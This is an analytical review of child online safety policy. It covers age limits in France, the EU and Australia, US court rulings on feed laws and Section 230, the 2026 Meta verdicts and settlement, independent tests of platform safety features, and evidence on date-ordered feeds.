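The decision leaves room for a narrower law. President Emmanuel Macron asked for a "legally strong" new text that parliament could adopt by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*. Euronews' *France submits new proposal to ban social media for under-15s* (2026) reports that the government had submitted a new proposal by mid-September. The judges gave their reasons together, so it is unclear whether fixing one or two of the faults would be enough.

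Smalley describes three age tiers in the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act. Children under 13 could not have an account, though a parent could use a tool to limit an adult's device to child-friendly videos. At 13 and 14, a child could have a "mini account" inside a parent's account, with limited contacts and at most an hour of use a day. From 15, children could open their own accounts, and the act's design rules would protect them until 18.

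A company might be able to avoid these tiers by changing its app's design. If the tiers apply only to services that meet the leaked draft's definition of "risky", an app that showed only posts from followed accounts and blocked strangers' messages could admit 13-year-olds in their own right. The French law offered no such option. A small photo-sharing app might make these changes, but TikTok would have to give up most of what people use it for.

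### The case for a limit

Haidt and Rausch have set out the argument for age limits with two colleagues in Haidt, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *Why Parental Consent Policies for Social Media Do Not Help Families*. Its central part concerns a collective trap:

1. Many parents allow an account because other children have one, and not because they think their own child is ready.
2. A family that refuses alone risks isolating its child.
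3. Most families would therefore be better off if all of them refused, but none can bring that about by itself.
4. A limit that binds everyone solves the problem, and a limit that parents can waive brings it back.

For the first premise, they cite a 2025 poll that Haidt's team helped run. In it, 54% of American parents said they had felt they had to give their children social media because so many other families had done so. For the third, they rely on the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, in which students who wanted payment to leave TikTok on their own would have paid $24 to have everyone at their university leave. But the participants were adults, and a 13-year-old might put a different price on leaving.

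The fourth premise depends on how many children really leave. In a class of 30, Australia's decline in account-holding would mean that about 13 pupils had accounts, down from 16. That small change could be enough to relieve the pressure on parents who give in once half the class has an account, but it would make no difference to parents who give in at a third. The evaluation has signs of both outcomes. Fewer parents felt pressure to conform, but 28.4% still worried that their child would be left out, about the same as before.

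Haidt and colleagues give another reason to oppose parental consent, which is that it does not make an addictive service any safer for a child going through puberty, when the brain is especially malleable. They also point out that social media companies prefer consent schemes. Their position is hard to reconcile with the French decision, which faulted the ban partly because parents could not lift it. The KIDS Act's mini accounts might satisfy the judges better, but parents would come under pressure again when their children turn 13.

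Another argument for an age limit is that companies evade design rules, as the limited effect of Britain's design code on children's feeds suggests. It's much simpler to check whether a 13-year-old can open an account than whether a ranking formula follows the rules. But Australia's results weaken this argument, because companies that were supposed to remove under-16s had often not even asked users' ages.

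### The case against

Opponents argue that children get round the limit. The Australian figures support them so far, although the main cause was that companies failed to act, which regulators can punish. Australia's government compares the limit to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Schaefer reports that the EU's expert panel made a similar comparison with smacking bans in Germany and Sweden, which were hard to enforce but changed how parents behaved. A limit that many children evade can therefore be worth having if it changes what families think is normal. The share of Australian children who thought most of their peers used social media fell, which is consistent with such a change, though heavy news coverage could also explain it.

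Evasion does further harm when it makes children secretive. After the limit began, a third of the parents whose children used social media did not know that they used it. That share rose only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. A girl hiding an account may be slower to tell her parents about a threatening message. Some of the parents who did not know may simply have assumed that the law had worked.

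The second objection is that a limit isolates some children, especially those whose support is mainly online and those with family overseas. The Australian averages can neither confirm nor rule this out. About one child in five reported a negative effect, but the sample was too small to examine these groups separately, and many of the children most at risk of isolation may have kept their accounts.

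The third objection is that restricting access only for children "weakens the incentive to redesign products", as Jessica Galissaire of the think tank Interface told Schaefer. On this argument, companies make services safer for children when the law treats children as users. Once an age limit officially excludes children, a company can say that it has no young users to protect, even though many remain and use a service that nobody has designed for them.

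This is a good argument against an age limit with no other duties attached. It is weaker against a limit that ends when the service becomes safe, because the company could win young users back by redesigning it. The Dutch coalition government wants such a limit, with a minimum age of 15 "as long as social media are not sufficiently safe", according to *Een Minimumleeftijd voor Sociale Media* (Leersen and Van Hoboken, 2026). Amnesty International also says that any ban must be temporary.

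The best-known statement from this side opposes bans less strongly than its press release does. 5Rights Foundation's press release, *Regulate tech, not kids, say 130+ organisations and experts*, criticises "quick-fix bans on kids", but the foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026) accepts "proportionate age restrictions" alongside safety measures. The signatories mainly ask for binding design standards for each age group, independent audits, and certification before a company launches or updates a service that minors can use.

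That last demand brings the signatories close to Haidt and his colleagues, who would also admit minors only after a company had proved its service safe. Neither group accepts parental consent as a substitute for safe design. Under either plan, children could not use TikTok if regulators refused to certify it. The two groups still disagree, mainly about what to do before anyone has tested the services. Haidt's group would keep children out during that period, while many of the signatories would rather fix the worst features first.

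### What evidence would decide between them?

An age limit can be tested fairly only in a country that enforces it. The eSafety Commissioner plans further surveys for at least two years, with larger samples, and will compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That comparison could mislead, because children who try hard to keep an account probably differ from those who give it up. If age checks worked, researchers could make a cleaner comparison by measuring whether sleep, loneliness and compulsive use changed in the months after teenagers turned 16 and regained access.

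Comparing California with Australia may help show whether design rules or an age limit works better. From January 2027, unless a court intervenes, under-16s in California will keep their accounts but lose personalised feeds and autoplay, while Australians of the same age are barred from having accounts. Researchers could track both groups from before the rules began, along with similar teenagers in places that have neither rule. If Californians came to sleep as well as Australians and kept more of their friends, that would favour design rules. The evidence would favour the age limit if there were a clear improvement only in Australia and isolated teenagers there did not become lonelier.

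Resolving the dispute about incentives requires evidence about companies rather than children. Researchers could run test accounts registered as belonging to 16- and 17-year-olds in Australia and in countries without an age limit, and record whether the feeds and default settings become safer at the same rate. If the Australian accounts became safer more slowly, that would be the first direct evidence for Galissaire's objection.

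## How have American courts treated design rules and design lawsuits?

Two parts of American law protect social media companies from rules and lawsuits that would succeed more easily elsewhere. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including what children say and read. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online services from liability for what their users post.

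Under the First Amendment, the kind of law decides how good the government's reasons must be:

- Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that single out speech for its content. The state must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally or without regard to its content. The state needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than it has to.
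- A law that regulates conduct and not speech needs only a rational basis, and nearly all such laws pass.

Rules about feeds would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny because much of the evidence of harm is correlational. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. Much therefore depends on whether courts treat feeds as speech.

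### Is a feed speech?

The industry's argument runs like this:

1. Ranking posts expresses an editorial judgement about what is worth seeing.
2. Editorial judgement is speech.
3. A law that limits how a company ranks a child's feed therefore limits speech, and the state must justify it under strict or intermediate scrutiny.

Courts have long accepted that editorial judgement is speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism. It applied the same principle to social media in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed.

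It is much less clear whether ranking always involves such a judgement. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, asked what would follow if an algorithm only showed each user whatever it predicted that user would like.

Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest answer so far in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Meta, Google and TikTok had asked him to block SB 976, the California law that requires a parent's consent for a minor's personalised feed. Each company said its feed carried a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies use software to choose what "this" is. The software shows a user cat videos because the user has watched similar videos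 before, not because anyone running the company thinks cats are good animals.

He contrasted this with content moderation. When a company bans hate speech or nudity, people have decided what they disapprove of, and SB 976 still allows such bans.

The ranking formula from the invented child's feed supports Davila's distinction. People at the company chose to give 0.1 points for each second of watching, whether the video is a diet video, a football lesson or a lecture on tax, so the weight puts a value on the viewer's reaction and not on the video's message. A company that cut the diet video's score because the video promotes starvation would be judging its message, which the law allows.

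Real feeds are harder to classify. Meta pointed out that *Moody* left open only the question of feeds that ignore independent content standards, whereas Facebook applies such standards to its feed. Davila answered that some moderation does not make the whole feed expressive. A higher court could easily disagree, since *Moody* does not explain how to separate the expressive parts of a feed from the rest. YouTube's head of engineering for recommendations also told the court that its system aims at long-term satisfaction, which sounds more like a view about what is worth watching. Davila compared feeds to "dumb pipes", quoting an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito that only two other justices had joined.

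Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the decision a blow to both the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The objection about minors doesn't depend on whether the feed is the company's speech, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. Mackey (2026) makes the same objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*.

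Davila answered that every post stays on the service and a child can search for it. The law therefore burdens children much less than a ban would, and that may be enough for it to survive intermediate scrutiny if a higher court decides that feeds are speech after all.

### California's feed laws in court

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued over SB 976 before it took effect. On 31 December 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) blocked parts of the law, including its limits on notifications at certain hours and its requirement to disclose information publicly, but did not block the rules on feeds.

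In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely agreed. It found the rule on hiding like counts probably unconstitutional and removed it, but left the rest of the law intact. It rejected the argument that the term "addictive feed" was too vague, and said it was too early to judge age checks that would not start until 2027.

The appeals court also held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of individual members, because feeds differ and a judge would have to examine each one. Meta, Google and TikTok therefore brought their own cases, which led to Davila's order of 5 August 2026. The order lets California enforce the consent rule and the requirement for a parental tool that limits a child's time on a personalised feed to an hour a day unless the parent changes the limit.

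The companies appealed. Later in August, a judge refused to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that they made the same request to the appeals court in September. All these rulings are preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could still show that the rules are unconstitutional.

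The same three companies sued in November over AB 1709, California's ban on personalised feeds for under-16s. Meta says in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google argues that it would frustrate YouTube's efforts to give under-16s a safe and enriching experience.

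The privacy group EPIC, which helped shape the law, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat arguments Davila rejected in August. That seems right about feeds, but AB 1709 is stricter than SB 976 because it gives parents no say. A judge who thinks teenagers have some right to recommendations will find the newer law harder to uphold.

### Design codes, age checks and app stores

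California's age-appropriate design code has been in court since 2022. A federal judge blocked all of it in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the block but kept it for the code's impact assessments. The judge blocked the whole code again in 2025, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned large parts of that order. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), several of the code's duties can now take effect while the case continues. The court kept some restrictions on data use and manipulative design blocked because it found them too vague.

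The judges rejected the impact assessments because companies would have had to state in writing whether lawful material on their services might harm children, and then plan to reduce children's exposure to it. The judges thought this made companies censor material on the state's behalf. Britain's code relies on much the same kind of assessment, so American legislators can't simply copy its central method.

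*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is the leading case on age checks. Texas requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to such material, so checking ages burdens only adults, and only incidentally.

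That reasoning is harder to apply to social media, where most posts are lawful for children to see, and lower courts have disagreed about it. In 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required a parent's consent for a child's account. The same year, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law during an appeal, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court let Florida enforce its restrictions on young teenagers' accounts.

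Courts have split in the same way over app store laws. A Texas judge blocked that state's law, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door, but the appeals court thought Texas would probably win.

| Kind of rule | Law | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on ranking by a minor's data | SB 976 | Enforceable during appeal |
| Time limit on the feed that a parent can change | SB 976 | Enforceable during appeal |
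| Hiding like counts | SB 976 | Blocked |
| No notifications at certain hours | SB 976 | Blocked |
| Written assessments of harmful content | California design code | Blocked |
| Parent's consent for any account | Arkansas, Ohio | Struck down in 2025 |
| Age checks for pornography | Texas | Upheld |
| Age checks and consent in app stores | Texas | In force during appeal |

Rules about what a company does with a child's data have held up best in court. Rules have held up less well when they require a company to assess lawful content, change what information it displays, or keep children off an entire service. There are exceptions to this pattern. For example, a court blocked a limit on nighttime notifications even though the limit applied regardless of their content.

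Results have depended partly on procedure and on which court hears the case. Since *Moody*, anyone who challenges a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which is difficult when the law covers thousands of different services. This is partly why NetChoice lost its challenge to SB 976's feed rules. The appeals courts that cover Texas and Florida have also been more sympathetic to the states than judges elsewhere.

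### Suing over the product

Families, school districts and states have also sued companies without waiting for new laws. Their main obstacle is Section 230, under which a court may not treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posted. A reader may be able to sue a magazine that prints a dangerous diet, but Section 230 protects Instagram if a user posts the same diet there.

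Lawyers therefore argue that the product itself is defective. This argument succeeded early in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. The parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because their complaint concerned a feature Snap had built, not anything another user had posted.

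A feed is a harder case because it is made of other people's posts. In 2024 a different appeals court considered a lawsuit over the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who had tried a choking challenge that TikTok recommended to her. The judges reasoned that if ranking is the platform's own speech, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody*, Section 230 does not cover it, since the law protects a service only from liability for other people's speech. In 2025 another appeals court reached the opposite result in a case about Facebook's algorithm.

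The more convincingly companies argue that a feed is their own expression when they challenge a state law, the easier it becomes for a family suing them to argue that Section 230 offers no protection. The companies' two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a publisher's choice among other people's articles can be both its own expression and an act of publishing, but a company has to persuade the judge of both.

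In 2023, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who handles most of these cases held that Section 230 barred claims that endless feeds and recommendation algorithms were design defects, but not claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks or accounts that were hard to delete. The companies appealed to stop the litigation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that it had no power to hear the appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. About 2,400 suits could go ahead, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Ninth Circuit has not decided how far Section 230 protects a feed.

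### Two verdicts in March 2026

The first trial over addictive design took place in a state court in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known by her initials, K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters for compulsive use that worsened her depression and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as the defendants.

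Jurors saw internal company documents and heard Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testify. Meta argued that the plaintiff's troubles came from a difficult family life. YouTube argued that it was not a social network and that she had used it little. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts she saw.

On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and found that they had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

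The sum is trivial for either company, but lawyers chose the case as a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. The verdict provides little evidence about children in general, because the jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's illness. A finding about her is compatible with almost any average effect on children.

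A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a consumer-protection case. State investigators had run accounts that posed as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received, and the state said Meta had misled the public about how safe its services were. The jury agreed that Meta had broken the law many times, and Meta said it would appeal. The state did not have to prove that Instagram had made any child ill, which is the claim with the weakest scientific support.

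### The Meta settlement

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August, accusing it of designing for compulsive use and hiding the risks. The trial also included claims by 29 states that Meta had collected data from under-13s without their parents' consent. Meta settled within ten days, denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

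JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas under a separate agreement. The main settlement is a consent judgment, so a court can enforce its terms like any other order. The judge entered it on 26 August and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

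The table combines accounts of the terms from JURIST, Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (2026), and Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

| Subject | What changes for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 am by default |
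| Notifications | Blocked by default from 10 pm to 7 am and during the school day |
| Likes | Teenagers do not see likes or other reactions to their posts |
| Filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | Meta must offer a non-personalised feed |
| Content | Controls on bullying and on material about eating disorders and self-harm |
| Age | Meta must use age-assurance measures |
| Parents | Stronger and simpler parental controls |
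| Oversight | An independent auditor |

Several of these terms go further than California managed to go through legislation. Courts blocked SB 976's rules on like counts and notification hours, but Meta has now accepted versions of both. A company can agree to limits that the state could not have imposed on it, and Meta had good reason to agree because it faced what Stanciuc describes as a $1.4 trillion demand.

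The settlement is much weaker than SB 976 on ranking, because it only requires Meta to offer a non-personalised feed, while SB 976 makes that feed the default unless a parent consents. Under the settlement, the child in the example would probably still see the diet video first, though the child's use would be limited to two hours a day.

The agreement also binds only Meta. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". According to Newsday, Meta will apply a stricter daily limit and a longer night-time block if its rivals sign up. Meta has a commercial interest in its rivals facing the same limits, but its argument is correct, because a child who spent two hours on Instagram and then two hours on TikTok would not get much more sleep.

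Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the sum "peanuts". Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so $17.1 billion is about one month's revenue. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the terms leave out protections that his state had already won on its own (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement does not end the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. EPIC also wants action on the data practices behind the feeds.

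### Will liability suppress lawful speech?

Opponents of the design suits fear that companies will protect themselves by removing anything a jury might later blame. A video in which a teenager describes recovering from anorexia earns a platform almost nothing, and one lost case could cost it millions, so removing every such video would be cheaper than risking a lawsuit. Teenagers who found those videos helpful would not be able to sue anyone over their removal.

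The plaintiffs reply that their claims concern autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling, which a company can change without deleting any posts. The Meta settlement partly supports this, since most of its terms concern time, alerts and the display of likes.

Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, makes the good point against the plaintiffs that an endless feed of videos of paint drying would addict nobody. If infinite scroll does harm only when the videos are interesting or upsetting, then a claim about the scroll is partly about the videos. This argument is strong for injuries such as eating disorders, where the subject of the posts matters, but less convincing for lost sleep. A child still scrolling at 2 am has lost sleep whether the videos were about dieting or football, and a company could prevent that with a night-time limit that applies to all videos.

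The risk to speech therefore depends on the remedy. Damages don't specify what a company must change, so a cautious company may delete too much content. An order that names the features to switch off makes this less likely, but Meta's settlement also includes content controls, which again raise the problem of filters removing helpful posts.

### Bills in Congress

The same dispute has held up the Kids Online Safety Act, the best-known federal bill. It would give platforms a duty of care to design their features to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Critics said a duty to prevent eating disorders would in practice become a duty to remove posts about them. The sponsors narrowed the duty to design features and reintroduced the bill in May 2025.

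House Republicans proposed their own version in December 2025. It drops the duty of care, requires reasonable policies against a shorter list of harms instead, and would override many state laws on the same subjects. A federal law like this would give children in most states some new protection, but children in California could lose the limits on feeds that the state has spent two years defending in court.

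## Do the safeguards work when tested?

For a safeguard to succeed, the company has to make the change it promised, the feature has to work as described, and children have to be better off as a result. For example, Meta announced Teen Accounts, a package of protective settings for under-18s on Instagram, in September 2024. Anyone can confirm that the package exists, and a tester with a fake account can find out whether a stranger can message a 14-year-old. Only a study of real teenagers can show whether fewer of them receive threats or lose sleep.

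### What companies have changed

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 63 were new defaults, 37 were tools such as parental controls, 21 gave families information and seven offered support. Nearly a third came in 2021, the year by which companies had to comply with Britain's design code.

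Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, concludes that regulation drove the changes. The timing supports this, but bad publicity may explain some of the 2021 peak, since Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal documents that year.

Counting announcements gives a private-by-default setting for millions of teenagers the same weight as a new help page. The count also depends on what companies choose to publish. Wood wrote to 50 companies for information, and only eight replied. Publicity is plentiful, though. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety posts that four companies published between 2019 and 2024, more than one a week.

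Wood's second report found 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Tools that a parent or child has to use had replaced defaults as the largest category of new measures at the four large companies. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that these companies had already built their main defaults and turned to measures that are easier to announce and harder to verify.

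The first half of that explanation is partly reassuring, since a company that has already made accounts private by default can't make that change again. But companies still have many other defaults to change, including autoplay and the profiled feed. Both reports come from a research centre that LSE runs with the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigned for the design code.

### Do the tools work as described?

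The best-known test of Teen Accounts is Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook safety director turned whistleblower, ran the test with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Campaign groups, including the Molly Rose Foundation, supported the report.

Meta's website listed 53 safety announcements for Instagram, and the team tested 47 of them. They set up iPhone accounts for invented teenagers, parents and adult strangers. They tried each feature as a teenager using the app normally, as a teenager trying to get round it, and as an outsider trying to reach a child.

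| Rating | What it means | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get round in under three minutes | 30 |
| Yellow | Works, but only reduces harm or has to be switched on | 9 |
| Green | Works as described, and is on by default or offered to the user | 8 |

Nine of the red features seemed to have disappeared. Others failed seriously. In March 2025 an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed that fault by the summer, but Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and those adults could then message them. A filter for offensive words did not block abuse sent between two teenagers' accounts.

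Reporting the abuse may not help much either. Fairplay cites Meta's estimates that fewer than 1% of users report a harmful experience and that 2% of those who report one get help. If both figures are right, fewer than two in 10,000 people with a harmful experience get help from Instagram.

The rating system is so strict that a seat belt would get only a yellow, because the passenger has to fasten it and it reduces injuries without preventing them all. The totals treat every announcement as equally important, so "64% red" does not mean that teenagers lack 64% of the protection Meta promised. The testers also did not measure how often real teenagers are harmed. Their individual findings are more useful than the percentage, because Meta can check each one and fix the problem.

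Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative" and said its features reduce harmful content and unwanted contact, according to SA Observer. The Independent reported that Meta also said the report misrepresented its work. Meta may be right that exposure has fallen, since a filter that a determined teenager can evade may still protect one who isn't trying to evade it. Meta has the data to show this and could let outsiders check the data.

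A larger round of tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026. Researchers checked 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and asked whether each one worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the results:

- 35 features passed.
- 34 were broken, and 12 of these were also too hard to find or set up.
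- Nine were missing.
- Eight worked but were buried in the settings.

Snapchat failed on 8 of its 11 features, Instagram on 20 of 29, TikTok on 12 of 24 and YouTube on about half of 22. Half of the 86 features would have passed if the companies had moved the eight buried ones somewhere easier to find and changed nothing else.

Every feature meant to stop users from bullying each other failed on all four services. Many filters relied on lists of banned words, so users could get past them by misspelling a word. After a search for eating disorder content on a teenager's account, TikTok suggested further searches drawn from pro-anorexia communities.

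The safeguards that worked were mostly simple. Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default, and TikTok's version for under-13s had no comments or messages. Laura Edelson, the computer scientist who led the study, concluded that safe defaults work very well, and that removing a risky function instead of trying to make it safer also works for the youngest users.

Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the companies largely disputed the findings. TikTok told Northeastern that an internal review had confirmed its features were working as intended. YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. That figure describes how parents feel and excludes those who never found the tools.

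Nobody outside this group of researchers appears to have repeated the tests. Tech Policy Press also names Edelson as an author of the 2025 review, and i24NEWS reports in *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* that the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, supported the 2026 study. Snap points out in *Our response to The Heat Initiative/ParentsTogether Action Report* (2026) that the group's stated mission includes "catalyzing" litigation against technology companies. This is a better reason for others to repeat the tests than to dismiss them, because anyone with two phones can try to send the same message.

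### What children still encounter

A feature that works in a test may make little difference to what children see. Ofcom surveyed British children in March and April 2025, before the duties to protect them from harmful content took effect, and again in November and December. *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds in the second survey recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same share as in the first. The share who recalled bullying content rose from 58% to 62%. When Ofcom asked about one particular occasion, the most common answer, given by 35%, was that they had been scrolling through their feed.

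These figures are disappointing, but answers to the main question might not reflect a large improvement. A teenager who watches 100 videos a day sees 2,800 in four weeks. If 3% were harmful, that would be 84. Cutting the share to 0.3% would leave about eight, and the teenager would still truthfully answer "yes". The survey also covers games and messages, and the second round came only four or five months after the duties began. Ofcom would learn more by also asking children how often they saw such content, or by examining donated viewing histories.

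Another yearly British survey, Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026), had a similar result, finding no significant change in children's experiences of online harm. Age checks were the most visible change since July 2025, but Posos Devrani cites research by Internet Matters in which around a third of children said they had got past one, and more than a quarter of parents said they had let their child do so.

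In March 2026 Ofcom asked the largest services to make their feeds safer. Meta agreed to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube offered no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe. Ofcom has since used its legal powers to demand details of how all three keep harmful content away from children.

Almost nothing is known about whether these safeguards have improved children's health. The British government wrote in *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) that policymakers need to understand the average effect of these technologies on all children, as well as the severe harm to some. Australia's evaluation of its age limit, a rare attempt to follow children before and after a rule, found no early change in sleep or well-being. No comparable study seems to exist for Teen Accounts, Britain's codes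 or the EU guidelines.

### Removing personalisation

Legislators have gone further in restricting personalised feeds than with any other remedy, and California will ban them for under-16s in January. But this is the remedy researchers have tested least on children. All the experiments with date-ordered feeds have been on adults, and most were about politics.

In the 2020 US election experiment, Facebook and Instagram users with date-ordered feeds spent much less time on the services. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that these feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both services, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so its ranked feed may have contained less misinformation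 than usual.

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) by showing about 800 users posts from their ranked feed and from a date-ordered one. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred its posts overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it selected. These results are a reason not to treat engagement as a measure of what people want.

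Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), that assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or date-ordered feed for seven weeks. Turning ranking on made users' opinions more conservative, but turning it off did not reverse the change. The researchers attribute this to new accounts that people followed because of the ranked feed and kept following afterwards.

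The same thing could happen to a teenager who follows several extreme-diet accounts because a feed recommended them. If the service then switches to showing posts from followed accounts, the teenager will keep seeing diet videos. A company that removes personalisation should therefore also invite children to review whom they follow.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned against date-ordered feeds in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a rule that would make services prompt users to turn ranking off. Constantin (2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*) reports his claim that with these feeds, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply. He said such a feed becomes "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

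Constantin replies that the Australian legislation is meant to reduce engagement. That is a fair answer to the engagement figure, though the fall could reflect fewer messages between friends as well as less late-night scrolling. The fall in satisfaction is a better objection, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know whom Instagram asked, how long they had used the feed and whether any were teenagers.

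Brands that post often can crowd out friends in a date-ordered feed, but limiting how many posts the service shows from each account would partly fix this. If a child follows 40 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post four times a day, friends supply only 22% of the feed. Showing at most one post a day from each account would raise their share to 53%, without any profiling.

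In their June 2026 report, Hales and Hawkins of the Future of Privacy Forum list the trade-offs of non-personalised feeds, which may expose users to more spam, abuse and misinformation, make relevant posts harder to find, and limit protections that depend on knowing something about the user. The forum works closely with industry, has large technology companies among its supporters, and based its account of the risks partly on closed meetings with stakeholders.

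Their first point fits the increase in untrustworthy posts in 2020. Their last point is weaker, because a filter requires the child's age but not a record of which videos the child finished. A date-ordered feed can still leave out pornography and self-harm content if the company keeps its filters running.

Australia may provide the first large test of removing algorithmic sorting. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, expects other governments to watch the results, but the rule was still a proposal in late October. An optional switch would also be hard to evaluate because people who turn ranking off probably differ from those who leave it on.

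### Time limits and parental controls

Few families use parental controls. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 20 million teenagers in the United States used Snapchat and that parents had linked to about 400,000 of their accounts, or 2%. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. These figures are old, and companies have promoted the tools heavily since. Wood's first report also found evidence of low use and limited effectiveness.

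Defaults reach far more children. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds with Teen Accounts had kept the built-in restrictions. Teens that age need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, which helps explain the figure. The figure also leaves out children who gave Instagram an adult's age. Even so, the gap between 97% and 10% is too large to attribute to differences in counting.

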